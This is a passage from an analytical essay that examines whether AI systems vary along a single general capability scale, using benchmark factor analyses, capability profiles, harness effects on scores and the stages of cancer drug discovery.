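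It is also unclear whether one should control for size. If adding parameters makes a model better at many tasks, that improvement is real. Zhu makes the same point about release date, which reflects better data and methods as well as the passing of time. Whether to adjust depends on the comparison. Someone who wants to know whether a model from 2023 could match one from 2026 should leave the trend in, because the newer model is better at almost everything, while someone choosing between two models from the same month should take it out.

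Krakauer also grouped his models by release period, and the general factor seemed to weaken over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the next six months, and 64% among the four newest. He attributes the decline to developers' approaches diverging, with some models trained to reason at length and others built around tools.

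The last figure means very little. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on those four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more, and chance patterns are even stronger with only four models. He acknowledges that these data cannot confirm a second factor. The earlier drop may also have a simpler cause than separate development, since models from a six-month period are likely to differ less in general ability than models from a whole year. If the general factor accounts for 64% of the variance in a score and specific skills for 36%, halving the spread in general ability cuts the general part to a quarter, or 16, while the specific part stays at 36. The general factor then accounts for 16/52 of the variance, or about 31%, although nothing about how the models work has changed.

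### Similar models taking similar tests

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and use the same basic design. Many models will know a topic that the text covers well, and a model that learned from more of the text will know more about many topics. Thomson argued that human test scores correlate because the tests draw on many of the same small elements. His theory may fit these models better than it fits people. If so, the correlations between benchmark scores would reflect the text the models share, and we could infer little from them about a system that learned from something else, such as measurements of proteins.

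Many entries on the open leaderboard are even more closely related. Hardy and colleagues note that contributors often submit a slightly retrained, merged or compressed version of somebody else's model. A few popular model families can therefore dominate the results, and 4,000 entries give far less independent evidence than 4,000 people would. But near-copies do not always inflate the general factor. When Zhu kept only one entry for each underlying model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

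Developers also train their models for the benchmarks their customers look at. If a company works to improve its scores on five tests at once, those scores will rise together even if the tests require quite different skills. Human intelligence research has no real equivalent, since parents seldom raise a child to do well on a particular set of test questions.

The benchmarks resemble each other too. All of Kearns's questions were multiple-choice. Zhu left out the only benchmark with pictures because too few models had taken it. Yet a model's ability with pictures seems to differ from what its text scores would suggest. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests of human thinking and found that models generally did worse with images than with text. People did much better with images on the abstract pattern puzzles, averaging about 81%, compared with 43 or 44% with text. Scores on the adapted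 tests correlated with scores on standard benchmarks, but the tests also measured something those benchmarks miss.

When Krakauer added a harder test of general knowledge to his five benchmarks, the first component fell from 90% to 62% of the variance, and the new test's correlation with programming was only 0.04. Fewer models had taken all six tests, which may also have contributed to the drop. Still, a general factor from one set of benchmarks is a weak guide to performance on a task unlike any of them, and none of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's analysis covers laboratory work or how a drug behaves in the body.

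### The systems that are missing

These analyses leave out AlphaFold, as well as programs that read tumour scans or predict whether a molecule will be toxic, because they cannot answer written questions. A system usually needs a score on every benchmark to be included, since a table that is mostly blank is hard to analyse, and only general language models have scores on all of them. The sample therefore contains only systems designed to do many kinds of tasks.

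A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose four chatbots score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a language test and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a test of predicting protein structures. The correlation between the tests is 1. Adding one specialised program that scores 0 on language and 10 on proteins changes the correlation to −0.45. A single scale still ranks the four chatbots correctly on both tests, but it can't do so for all five systems. A scale based on language would put the best protein predictor last, while one based on proteins would put that program above the best chatbot.

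A defender of the one-dimensional view could fairly reply that it only concerns general models. The benchmark evidence would then support a claim like "a weaker chatbot will usually do worse than a stronger one". It would not support the claim that a less capable *system* cannot find a cancer treatment, because the systems most likely to be exceptions were not in the sample.

### Large gaps and small gaps

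Even among general models, a high loading on a general factor is compatible with many reversals. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.8, so that the general factor explains 0.8², or 64%, of the differences in its scores. That is close to the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found. A model's score on the test is then

score = 0.8 × *g* + 0.6 × *s*

Here *g* is the model's general level and *s* is its specific skill at this test. Both follow the usual bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent. The weight on *s* is 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

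If one model is half a standard deviation lower than another on *g*, it scores on average 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 lower on the test. But each model also has some skill specific to the test, and the difference between the two models' specific contributions has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. The weaker model scores higher whenever its specific advantage exceeds 0.4, or about 0.47 of that standard deviation, which on a bell curve happens 32% of the time. If the weaker model is two standard deviations lower on *g*, it needs an advantage of 1.6 and scores higher only 3% of the time.

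The table gives the weaker model's chance of winning on one test for three loadings.

| Gap on *g*, in standard deviations | Loading 0.7 | Loading 0.8 | Loading 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 32% | 23% |
| 1 | 24% | 17% | 7% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% | 0.2% |

Zhu's first component explains 79.4% of the variance, which corresponds to a typical loading of about 0.89. Even with a factor that strong, a model half a standard deviation behind another would still score higher on nearly a quarter of benchmarks. A single number is therefore a fair guide to which model will do better only when the gap between them is large.

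The weaker model's chance of winning at least one task grows with the number of tasks. With ten tests that each have a loading of 0.8 and independent specific skills, a model half a standard deviation behind has a 98% chance of winning at least one. The stronger model will therefore almost never be at least as good at everything. Even at a gap of two standard deviations, the weaker model has a 26% chance of winning at least one test.

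Hardy and colleagues found a similar difference between broad and fine rankings in real data. They ranked the models again by their estimated general factor, after adjusting for differences such as who submitted each model and how it was tuned. About 90% of the top tenth of the original leaderboard stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The leaderboard was good at separating strong models from weak ones but very bad at identifying the best. People who discuss whether a slightly older or smaller model would be good enough for medical research are usually comparing models near the top, where the general factor is least informative.

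The 32% probably overstates how often the weaker model is truly better, because *s* includes luck and flaws in the test as well as skill. Even the model that wins a comparison may be too weak to find a useful treatment. But assuming that specific skills are independent may make exceptions look more scattered than they are. In Krakauer's data, scores in competition mathematics and graduate science were still correlated after he removed the general component. If that pattern holds more widely, a model that trails overall but wins on one hard science test is likely to win on related ones too, and its advantage could extend to much of a field.

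## Capability profiles of AI systems

A ranking shows which of two AI systems is stronger overall, but not what either can do. Capability profiles show this, and systems can have very different patterns of strengths and weaknesses.

A chess engine has one of the narrowest capability profiles. Stockfish plays better than any human by examining huge numbers of possible sequences of moves and estimating how good the resulting positions are. But all it can do is take in a chess position and return a move, so it can't read a sentence, add up a bill or play draughts.

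A frontier language model, one of the most capable at a given time, has some skill at a vast range of tasks, but is very good at some and very poor at others. A trained professional, such as a radiologist, has an adult's ordinary abilities plus one speciality that took many years to learn. The radiologist has read far less than the language model, but can handle equipment and remember last month's patients. The professional, the language model and a chess engine each do something better than the other two, so none of them can match another at every task.

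Treating a job as a list of tasks can be misleading. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, she writes, AI has not replaced any radiologists and they are in short supply. Her explanation is that a job also requires people to connect tasks and adapt to changes. That is plausible, though employment depends on regulation and demand as well as on what the software can do.

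### Scoring models on ten human abilities

One way to profile an AI model is to give it the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's hierarchy with Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence.

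| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

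GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, such as what a user said the day before. Its scores also varied within a single ability. It earned half the marks for interpreting pictures but none for visual reasoning, such as deciding which of several shapes is a rotated copy of another.

These scores are people's judgements about whether a model can do certain kinds of tasks, so another grader might reach a somewhat different total. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They warn that a model could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia if it scored zero on memory storage. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but this goes too far if it means that one weakness limits every task, because forgetting yesterday's conversation doesn't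 prevent a model from proving a theorem today.

The more serious limitation for cancer research is that a perfect score would require no professional expertise. The knowledge tests cover what most well-educated people have come across, so an oncologist and a lawyer could get identical scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out six physical or sensory abilities that are in the underlying theory. These include touch and control of movement, which people use in laboratory work.

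### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 18 scales for what a question demands, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person to answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of these questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

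A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To estimate ability in logic, for example, Zhou and colleagues used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher than logic. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3, because the model's success rate at each level would be the same.

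Once tasks and models are on the same scales, they can be compared directly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's levels add up to 9 and the required levels to only 5, but under the threshold rule the model will probably fail because it is two levels short on the second ability.

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models and found that several were stronger than another model on some abilities but weaker on others. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. One of these reasoning models, with 32 billion parameters, answered 74.8% of all the questions correctly, while Llama, with 405 billion, answered 68.3%. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research,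 says that newer models generally beat older ones, but not on every ability.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict which questions each model would get right, using ratings of each question's demands. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one the model got wrong, where guessing would score 50%. The average was 84% for familiar kinds of question, 81% for new kinds of task and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft's reported "~88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama appears to be this measure, since the paper gives 0.88 and 0.87 for those models on familiar tasks. Profiles are therefore useful for prediction, but less so for unfamiliar work such as finding a new cancer treatment, which is less familiar than any benchmark.

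Even 18 scales are coarse for medical purposes. The applied science scale groups medicine with law, business and agriculture, so a model that is excellent at contracts and poor at pharmacology could get a middling score that describes neither ability.

The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, published its method in Nature in 2026 but acknowledged that much stronger models had appeared since the first version. It also compared two alternatives. Google DeepMind proposed a different list of abilities in March 2026, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has experts assign levels to AI systems instead of calculating them from test results. The team considers the choice of list less important than checking whether the resulting profiles predict success.

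### Where leading models cross

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) compares the company's new flagship model with rivals, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table below shows some of the scores OpenAI published. All are percentages except those in the last row, and a dash means that OpenAI gave no score.

| Test | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
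| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6 | 87.8 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many fields) | 57.2 | 65.0 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96.0 | 93.7 | 95.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 57.9 | 55.8 | 19.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (overall score) | 61.2 | 65.7 | 58.7 |

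Astra scores almost ten points higher than Fable on FrontierMath and almost eight points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, so neither model is better on both. Gemini Flash is seven points below Fable on the overall index. It scores higher than Fable on graduate-level science and on one test of software engineering, but nearly 37 points lower on command-line tasks.

Small gaps in such a table may come from how each company ran the test. With tools, a model can search the web and run programs, but the tools and rules vary. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that reproduces Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. This 7.9-point difference is about the same as the gap between Astra and Fable, so different tools could in principle explain the whole gap.

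OpenAI also ran Astra in its own research environment and reported the best score at any level of effort. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, points out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This is a reason to want independent tests, though it isn't evidence of cheating.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests, also put Astra ahead of Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 59% to 52%. That gap is more than three times as large as the one in OpenAI's results. It also found that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the quality of its presentations and on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of economically valuable work. The drop on GDPval-AA was about 45 Elo points, which by the usual formula means that judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. So a newer model can be better in most respects and slightly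 worse in others.

### How the software around a model changes its profile

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines what the model sees at each step and what it can keep from earlier steps, and it can greatly change the model's score.

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. The puzzles are small games without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of them. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It was 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps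 and condense long histories.

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but effort explains little of the difference between them. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the other harness. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively. The same model can therefore look very poor or nearly perfect at learning new games, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning it can keep.

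Both figures are accurate, because capability depends on the conditions. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those older scores were probably obtained without the special features, so 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with those models. The higher score is more relevant to someone who wants to use Astra, provided that their software includes the same features.

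The same distinction applies to people. A doctor without access to patients' records would make many more mistakes, but we wouldn't conclude that the doctor was unintelligent. If a cancer laboratory gets poor results from a model, it may need better software for tracking past experiments rather than a more capable model.

### Why the profiles are jagged

A capability profile is jagged when it combines high skill at some tasks with surprising failures at others. Mitchell writes that in people, but not in AI, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks. Jaggedness is compatible with the strong general factor in benchmark scores, because that factor only describes how models differ from one another. A model that beats its rivals at both mathematics and science may still fail an easy puzzle, perhaps one that its rivals also fail.

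GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. A factor analysis would not detect this large gap in their abilities if all models shared it. The ADeLe Team accepts this point, so it is odd that the team also calls it inconsistent to believe both that language models have one to three underlying abilities and that their capability profiles are jagged.

One cause of jaggedness is uneven training data. Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5 strongest in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where there is a vast amount of text to learn from. Much practical skill, such as noticing that a cell culture looks slightly wrong, is never written down. Training data may also include the test questions. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests it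 had partly memorised the answers.

A model can also learn to rely on the wrong clue in its training data. In a 2018 case that Mitchell describes, a program learned to identify cancerous skin lesions from photographs. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in the training pictures of malignant lesions. Such a program can score well on similar photographs but fail at a clinic that includes a ruler in all of its photographs or in none of them.

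Another likely cause is reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works well for mathematics problems with known answers and for software with automated tests. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research question, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

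The differences between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol fit this explanation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored nearly 15 points higher than Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 32 points higher on a test of working out how software functions without its source code. It scored only about 2 points higher on an internal medicinal chemistry test and less than 1 point higher on a life science benchmark. However, the tests differ in difficulty and quality, and OpenAI may have put more effort into some subjects than others.

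R&D World describes a similar pattern in AI research agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long projects. Given six days and $3,000, the agents reviewed literature, wrote programs and ran experiments capably. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers were bad enough to be rejected.

There is some evidence that training on checkable problems also improves other abilities. Zhou and colleagues were surprised to find that reasoning models, whose training relies heavily on such problems, were better at questions about what other people think and want. They used only about 300 of those questions, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, progress in mathematics could also improve abilities that nobody can grade automatically.

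A further cause is that language models' parameters normally stay fixed while people use them, so a conversation today doesn't change the model that answers tomorrow. Training on more text or more mathematics problems won't fix that. Mitchell's broader version of this explanation is that models lack bodies and drives of their own and passively predict the next word, whereas people actively seek information. That describes a model's initial training well, but current systems less well. On 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, where exploring is part of the task, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, though it had the more helpful harness.

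### Whether the gaps are closing

Defenders of a single scale can reply that jaggedness is temporary. If so, models should now do well on the tasks they failed in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so the evidence has to come from other tests of similar abilities.

AI systems have improved most clearly at working out unstated rules. GPT-5 scored zero at inferring a hidden rule from feedback on its guesses, but a year later Astra could do something at least as difficult in the ARC-AGI-3 games. This weakness has largely disappeared for small games with fixed rules, although the result with the Standard harness shows that it can return when the model loses track of its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize also notes that the games are less complex and open-ended than the real world.

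Some visual skills have improved just as suddenly. On an OpenAI test based on sheet music for string quartets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and Astra scored 0.84. Astra also located items on a computer screen correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for Sol. Neither test involves mentally rotating shapes, one of the visual reasoning tasks that GPT-5 failed, so that weakness may remain.

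Astra still has a gap in long-term memory, though not the same one as before. It can find details in very long texts almost without error, and in OpenAI's programming software it can keep notes and search earlier parts of a project. But these memories are stored outside the model, which has to look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one ability to hide a weakness in another. They argue that putting everything into a long text is expensive and won't work for projects that last weeks. If the notes work, they serve a user as well as a memory would, unless the project depends on experience that nobody thought to write down, as long scientific projects often do.

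AI models still make up facts. GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding this, and *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that a later OpenAI model led several benchmarks but still had trouble distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't. OpenAI says Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol. The test seems to concern false claims about the model's own abilities, so it may reveal little about false claims in medicine.

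Another failure Mitchell cites, from researchers at Apple, is harder to judge. They added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, and in 2025 every model they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of the kiwis are rather small. The total is 190, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. A high score on FrontierMath doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid this mistake, because the mistake comes from failing to ignore an irrelevant detail, not from a lack of mathematical ability. Only a new test with altered problems would show whether current models still make it.

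Some reported failures are due to faulty test questions, because a model can answer such a question sensibly and still be marked wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, to be invalid.

The evidence is also biased, because researchers keep replacing mastered benchmarks with harder ones, as ARC Prize already plans to do. The newest tests will therefore tend to make models look uneven even if the number of real gaps is shrinking. The research agents' weak hypotheses may be an example, since nobody would have noticed them when models could not yet run the experiments.

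Raising a model's weakest abilities to human level would not make its profile flat. Suppose a future model matched a well-educated adult on all ten abilities and stayed as far ahead of people in arithmetic as computers are now. Its lowest scores would be at human level and its highest far above that. Another model could have its highest scores elsewhere, so each could still outperform the other at some tasks, and a free chess engine might still beat both at chess.

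## What finding a cancer treatment requires

Most new cancer drugs go through four stages. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein that a tumour needs in order to grow or to hide from the immune system. They design a drug or another therapy that acts on the target, test it on cells and animals, and then test it on patients. The stages overlap, and researchers often return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

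| Stage | Abilities | Data | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Understanding the disease, combining scattered evidence | Genes and proteins in tumours, past failures | Gene sequencers, microscopes, cell cultures |
| Designing a treatment | Chemistry, protein design | Protein shapes, effects of known drugs | Computers, facilities for making molecules |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Planning experiments, manual skill, reading unclear results | Responses of cells and animals | Laboratories, animals |
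| Trials in patients | Medical judgement, statistics, organisation | Patients' outcomes | Hospitals, drug factories, volunteers |

General reasoning helps most with choosing a target and planning experiments, because both involve connecting evidence from many fields. Specialised skill matters most in designing the treatment and doing the laboratory work. Neither can shorten the time it takes for mice to age or for doctors to learn whether patients survive five years. The stages also fit the threshold rule better than the weighted sum, since a well-designed molecule won't help anyone if it acts on the wrong target.

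### Choosing a target

A tumour differs from healthy tissue in many ways, and researchers have to find the differences that matter for treatment. *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail* describes how they catalogued genes that cause cancer when they mutate or become overactive, and others that cause it when a cell loses them. Later they learned to measure proteins on a large scale. This helped because a gene can look almost normal while the cell makes far too much or too little of its protein. But an unusual protein level may be a result of the cancer rather than a cause, and blocking the protein may harm healthy organs that also need it.

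A bad choice is often discovered only years later, when the drug is tested in patients. According to deepphenotype, in *Sources & Evidence*, 66% of failures in the last phase of trials between 2007 and 2010 happened because the drug didn't work well enough, and 21% because it wasn't safe. The drug company AstraZeneca reviewed its own projects from 2005 to 2010 and found three recurring problems: weak evidence for the target, too little of the drug reaching it, and the wrong choice of patients. Its success rate rose after it imposed stricter checks on all three. This is only a before-and-after comparison within one company, but it suggests that better early judgement can prevent some expensive late-stage failures.

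No single database identifies the best target, so choosing one requires weighing evidence from genetics, cell experiments and earlier failures. Language models can read far more of this evidence than a person can, and two Google systems have produced cancer hypotheses that laboratory tests supported.

In February 2025, Google researchers described an "AI co-scientist", in which several copies of the Gemini language model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them. They asked it for existing drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists picked some of its suggestions to test, and several of these slowed leukaemia cell growth in the laboratory at concentrations that doctors could plausibly reach in patients.

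C2S-Scale, which researchers at Google and Yale University released in October 2025, is more specialised. Its developers started with Gemma, a family of fairly small general language models, and trained it on data from individual cells, written as lists of genes in order of activity. Some tumours escape the immune system because they display too few of the protein fragments that immune cells recognise, and the developers were looking for a way to increase that display. The model predicted the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and identified silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug for which nobody had reported this effect. In tests on human cells, silmitasertib and a low dose of interferon, an immune signalling protein, together increased the display of these fragments by about 50%.

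C2S-Scale has 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it would surely score below any leading chatbot on a broad test of ability. It still made a correct and apparently new prediction about cancer cells, which is good evidence that a model can contribute to cancer research without being among the most capable overall. Size did help, however, because smaller versions of C2S-Scale missed the predicted effect.

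Neither result is a treatment. Many substances kill or change cancer cells in a dish and then fail in people. People also chose the question and ran the experiments in both cases.

### Designing a treatment

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on their target, so it helps to know the target's shape. Finding that shape used to be slow. Transformer reports that a doctoral student could spend most of their twenties trying to keep a handful of proteins still enough to image with an electron microscope. In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions of the shape of every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of those shapes by hand.

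This problem suited AI unusually well. AI had a large, clean database to learn from, because structural biologists had agreed in 1971 to collect their results in one standard format. Cancer Research UK's *Has AI solved drug discovery* (2026) calls this decision a "moment of real vision". The output was also well defined, since it was always a shape, and scientists could check a predicted shape against one they had measured. Emilia Javorsky, the physician at the Future of Life Institute, told the Center for Humane Technology that AlphaFold was therefore as much "a data story" as an AI story.

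AlphaFold's predictions have already helped drug designers. According to the Cancer Research UK article, they doubled the number of proteins that researchers can consider as drug targets, though this figure comes from an analysis by the writer's own laboratory. Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery, but only if we can trust it* describes a test in which software searched billions of compounds for ones that might fit a target. Protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold2 guided the search as well as measured ones did, though the researchers tried only two targets.

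A protein's shape is a small part of what a drug designer needs to know. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*, reports that David Ricks of Eli Lilly puts predicting protein structures at perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery. The fraction is a figure of speech. A drug molecule must also dissolve, reach the tumour, stay in the body long enough to work and not poison the patient. Some treatments aren't drug molecules. In CAR-T therapy, for example, doctors remove a patient's immune cells, alter them to attack the cancer and put them back.

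Specialised AI is also well suited to predicting whether a new compound will be toxic, for much the same reasons as it is to predicting protein structure. Drug companies have large libraries of compounds whose effects on people are already known, and a program can learn from them which features are associated with harm. Ricks prefers narrow models of this kind, and at this stage the evidence mostly supports his preference.

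### Tests in the laboratory and in animals

Researchers then test a promising treatment on cells in a dish and on animals, usually mice. Javorsky said in the interview that researchers can already cure cancer in mice, but she estimated that more than 90% of the treatments that work in mice do little or nothing for people.

Similar problems occur outside cancer. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in rats and mice, and found evidence of later human trials for only 20%. Of 83 drugs from that group whose later history was clear enough to classify, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury in question without major caveats. Success rates may differ in cancer, but the review shows that good results in rodents can be weak evidence that a treatment will work in people.

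Tumours are hard to study partly because researchers often use ones they have implanted in young, genetically similar mice, whereas a person's tumour may have evolved over many years. It is also hard to measure how a tumour changes because, as Transformer points out, examining a cell's contents usually kills it, so a tissue sample shows the tumour at only one moment. A clever AI system could choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

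Someone also has to carry out the experiments. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether language models could make up for a lack of practical skill. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some of the novices could use language models, while the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people compared with five, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

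The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help beginners more. The group with language models also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit is quite possible. But nearly everyone in both groups failed despite having the necessary information, so instructions don't seem to replace practical experience, at least for beginners.

A cancer laboratory would employ trained people rather than novices, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a model can help experts. It does support measuring knowledge and practical ability separately in a capability profile.

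Robots might eventually supply the missing skill. They already do some repetitive laboratory work and can run controlled tests on hundreds of tissue samples at once. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotechnology company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with tasks that require many small decisions based on faint signals, and that nobody can yet build anything like the human hand. A better language model alone would not overcome these limits.

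### How often cancer drugs fail in trials

Drug trials in patients usually have three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and finds a suitable dose, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III compares it with existing treatment in a larger group.

Only 4.7% of cancer drugs that enter phase I win approval, compared with 6.7% of drugs of all kinds, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which uses data collected between 2014 and 2023. Across all diseases, phase II is the hardest step, and only 28% of drugs pass it. The success rate for phase I has fallen from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40%, partly because companies now look for early signs of benefit and drop weak drugs sooner. Some of that fall is good news, since early failures cost less and involve fewer patients.

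In Vivo's 4.7% counts each combination of a drug and a disease separately, so a drug that fails against four cancers and works against a fifth has a success rate of 20%. The share of drugs that prove useful against at least one disease can therefore be higher than 4.7%. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* (2025) counted by drug instead. Of 261 first trials in people that began in the United States between 2007 and 2017, 27 led to an approved drug, or 10.3%, and some of the others may still succeed. An older estimate in *Association of Industry and Academic Sponsorship With Negative Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (2019) was also higher for each drug's main use only (11.4%) than for all its uses (3.4%).

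Even in phase III, most cancer trials fail. *Tumor-Specific Success Probabilities and Factors Associated With Phase III Trials* (Yamamoto, Iwase and Maeda, 2026) analysed 824 phase III cancer trials registered between 2007 and 2023. Only 43.4% achieved at least one of their main goals, which is an easier standard than approval. The rate was 58.1% for melanoma, a skin cancer, but 15.8% for pancreatic cancer and 14.3% for tumours of the brain and nervous system. The last two figures are rough because they come from only 19 and 14 trials. Even so, the differences suggest that cancer is several problems of varying difficulty.

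Yamamoto and colleagues also found that choosing patients by a biological marker, such as a particular mutation, was associated with 1.75 times the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this would raise a 40% chance to about 54%. Better reasoning about biology probably explains part of the difference, but the trials also differed in many other ways, and the features in the main analysis explained very little of which ones succeeded.

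### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI seems to have improved the molecules more than the choice of targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that 75 AI-discovered molecules for various diseases had entered trials since 2015, and that 67 were still in trials in 2023. Nearly 90% of the molecules that completed phase I succeeded, compared with 40 to 65% in the past, but the success rate in phase II was about 40%, which the review describes as normal.

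*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Success in Phase I depends largely on whether the molecule behaves well in the body, which AI is good at designing for. Success in Phase II depends on whether acting on the target helps the patient, and AI has not yet noticeably improved people's predictions of this.

The explanation fits what AI does well elsewhere, but the numbers support it only weakly. The sample was small, and a critic cited in the cancer drug review points out that most of these projects used well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A phase II success rate of 40% looks like an improvement next to In Vivo's 28%, but that comparison depends on which rate is taken as normal.

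Suppose AI raised the phase I success rate for cancer drugs from somewhere between 40 and 65% to 90%, and nothing else changed. The overall success rate would rise from 4.7% to between 6.5 and 10.6%. That would be a large gain for the industry, but about nine in ten drugs would still fail. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because some drugs that only just passed phase I would fail later.

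Rentosertib is the best-known case in which AI helped find both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, rather than cancer. In 2025 its developer, Insilico Medicine, published a phase IIa trial in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo.

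This is encouraging because the drug seems to have helped patients. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The trial also measured lung function, which can change within weeks. The company would have learned almost nothing in 12 weeks about whether the drug helped patients live longer.

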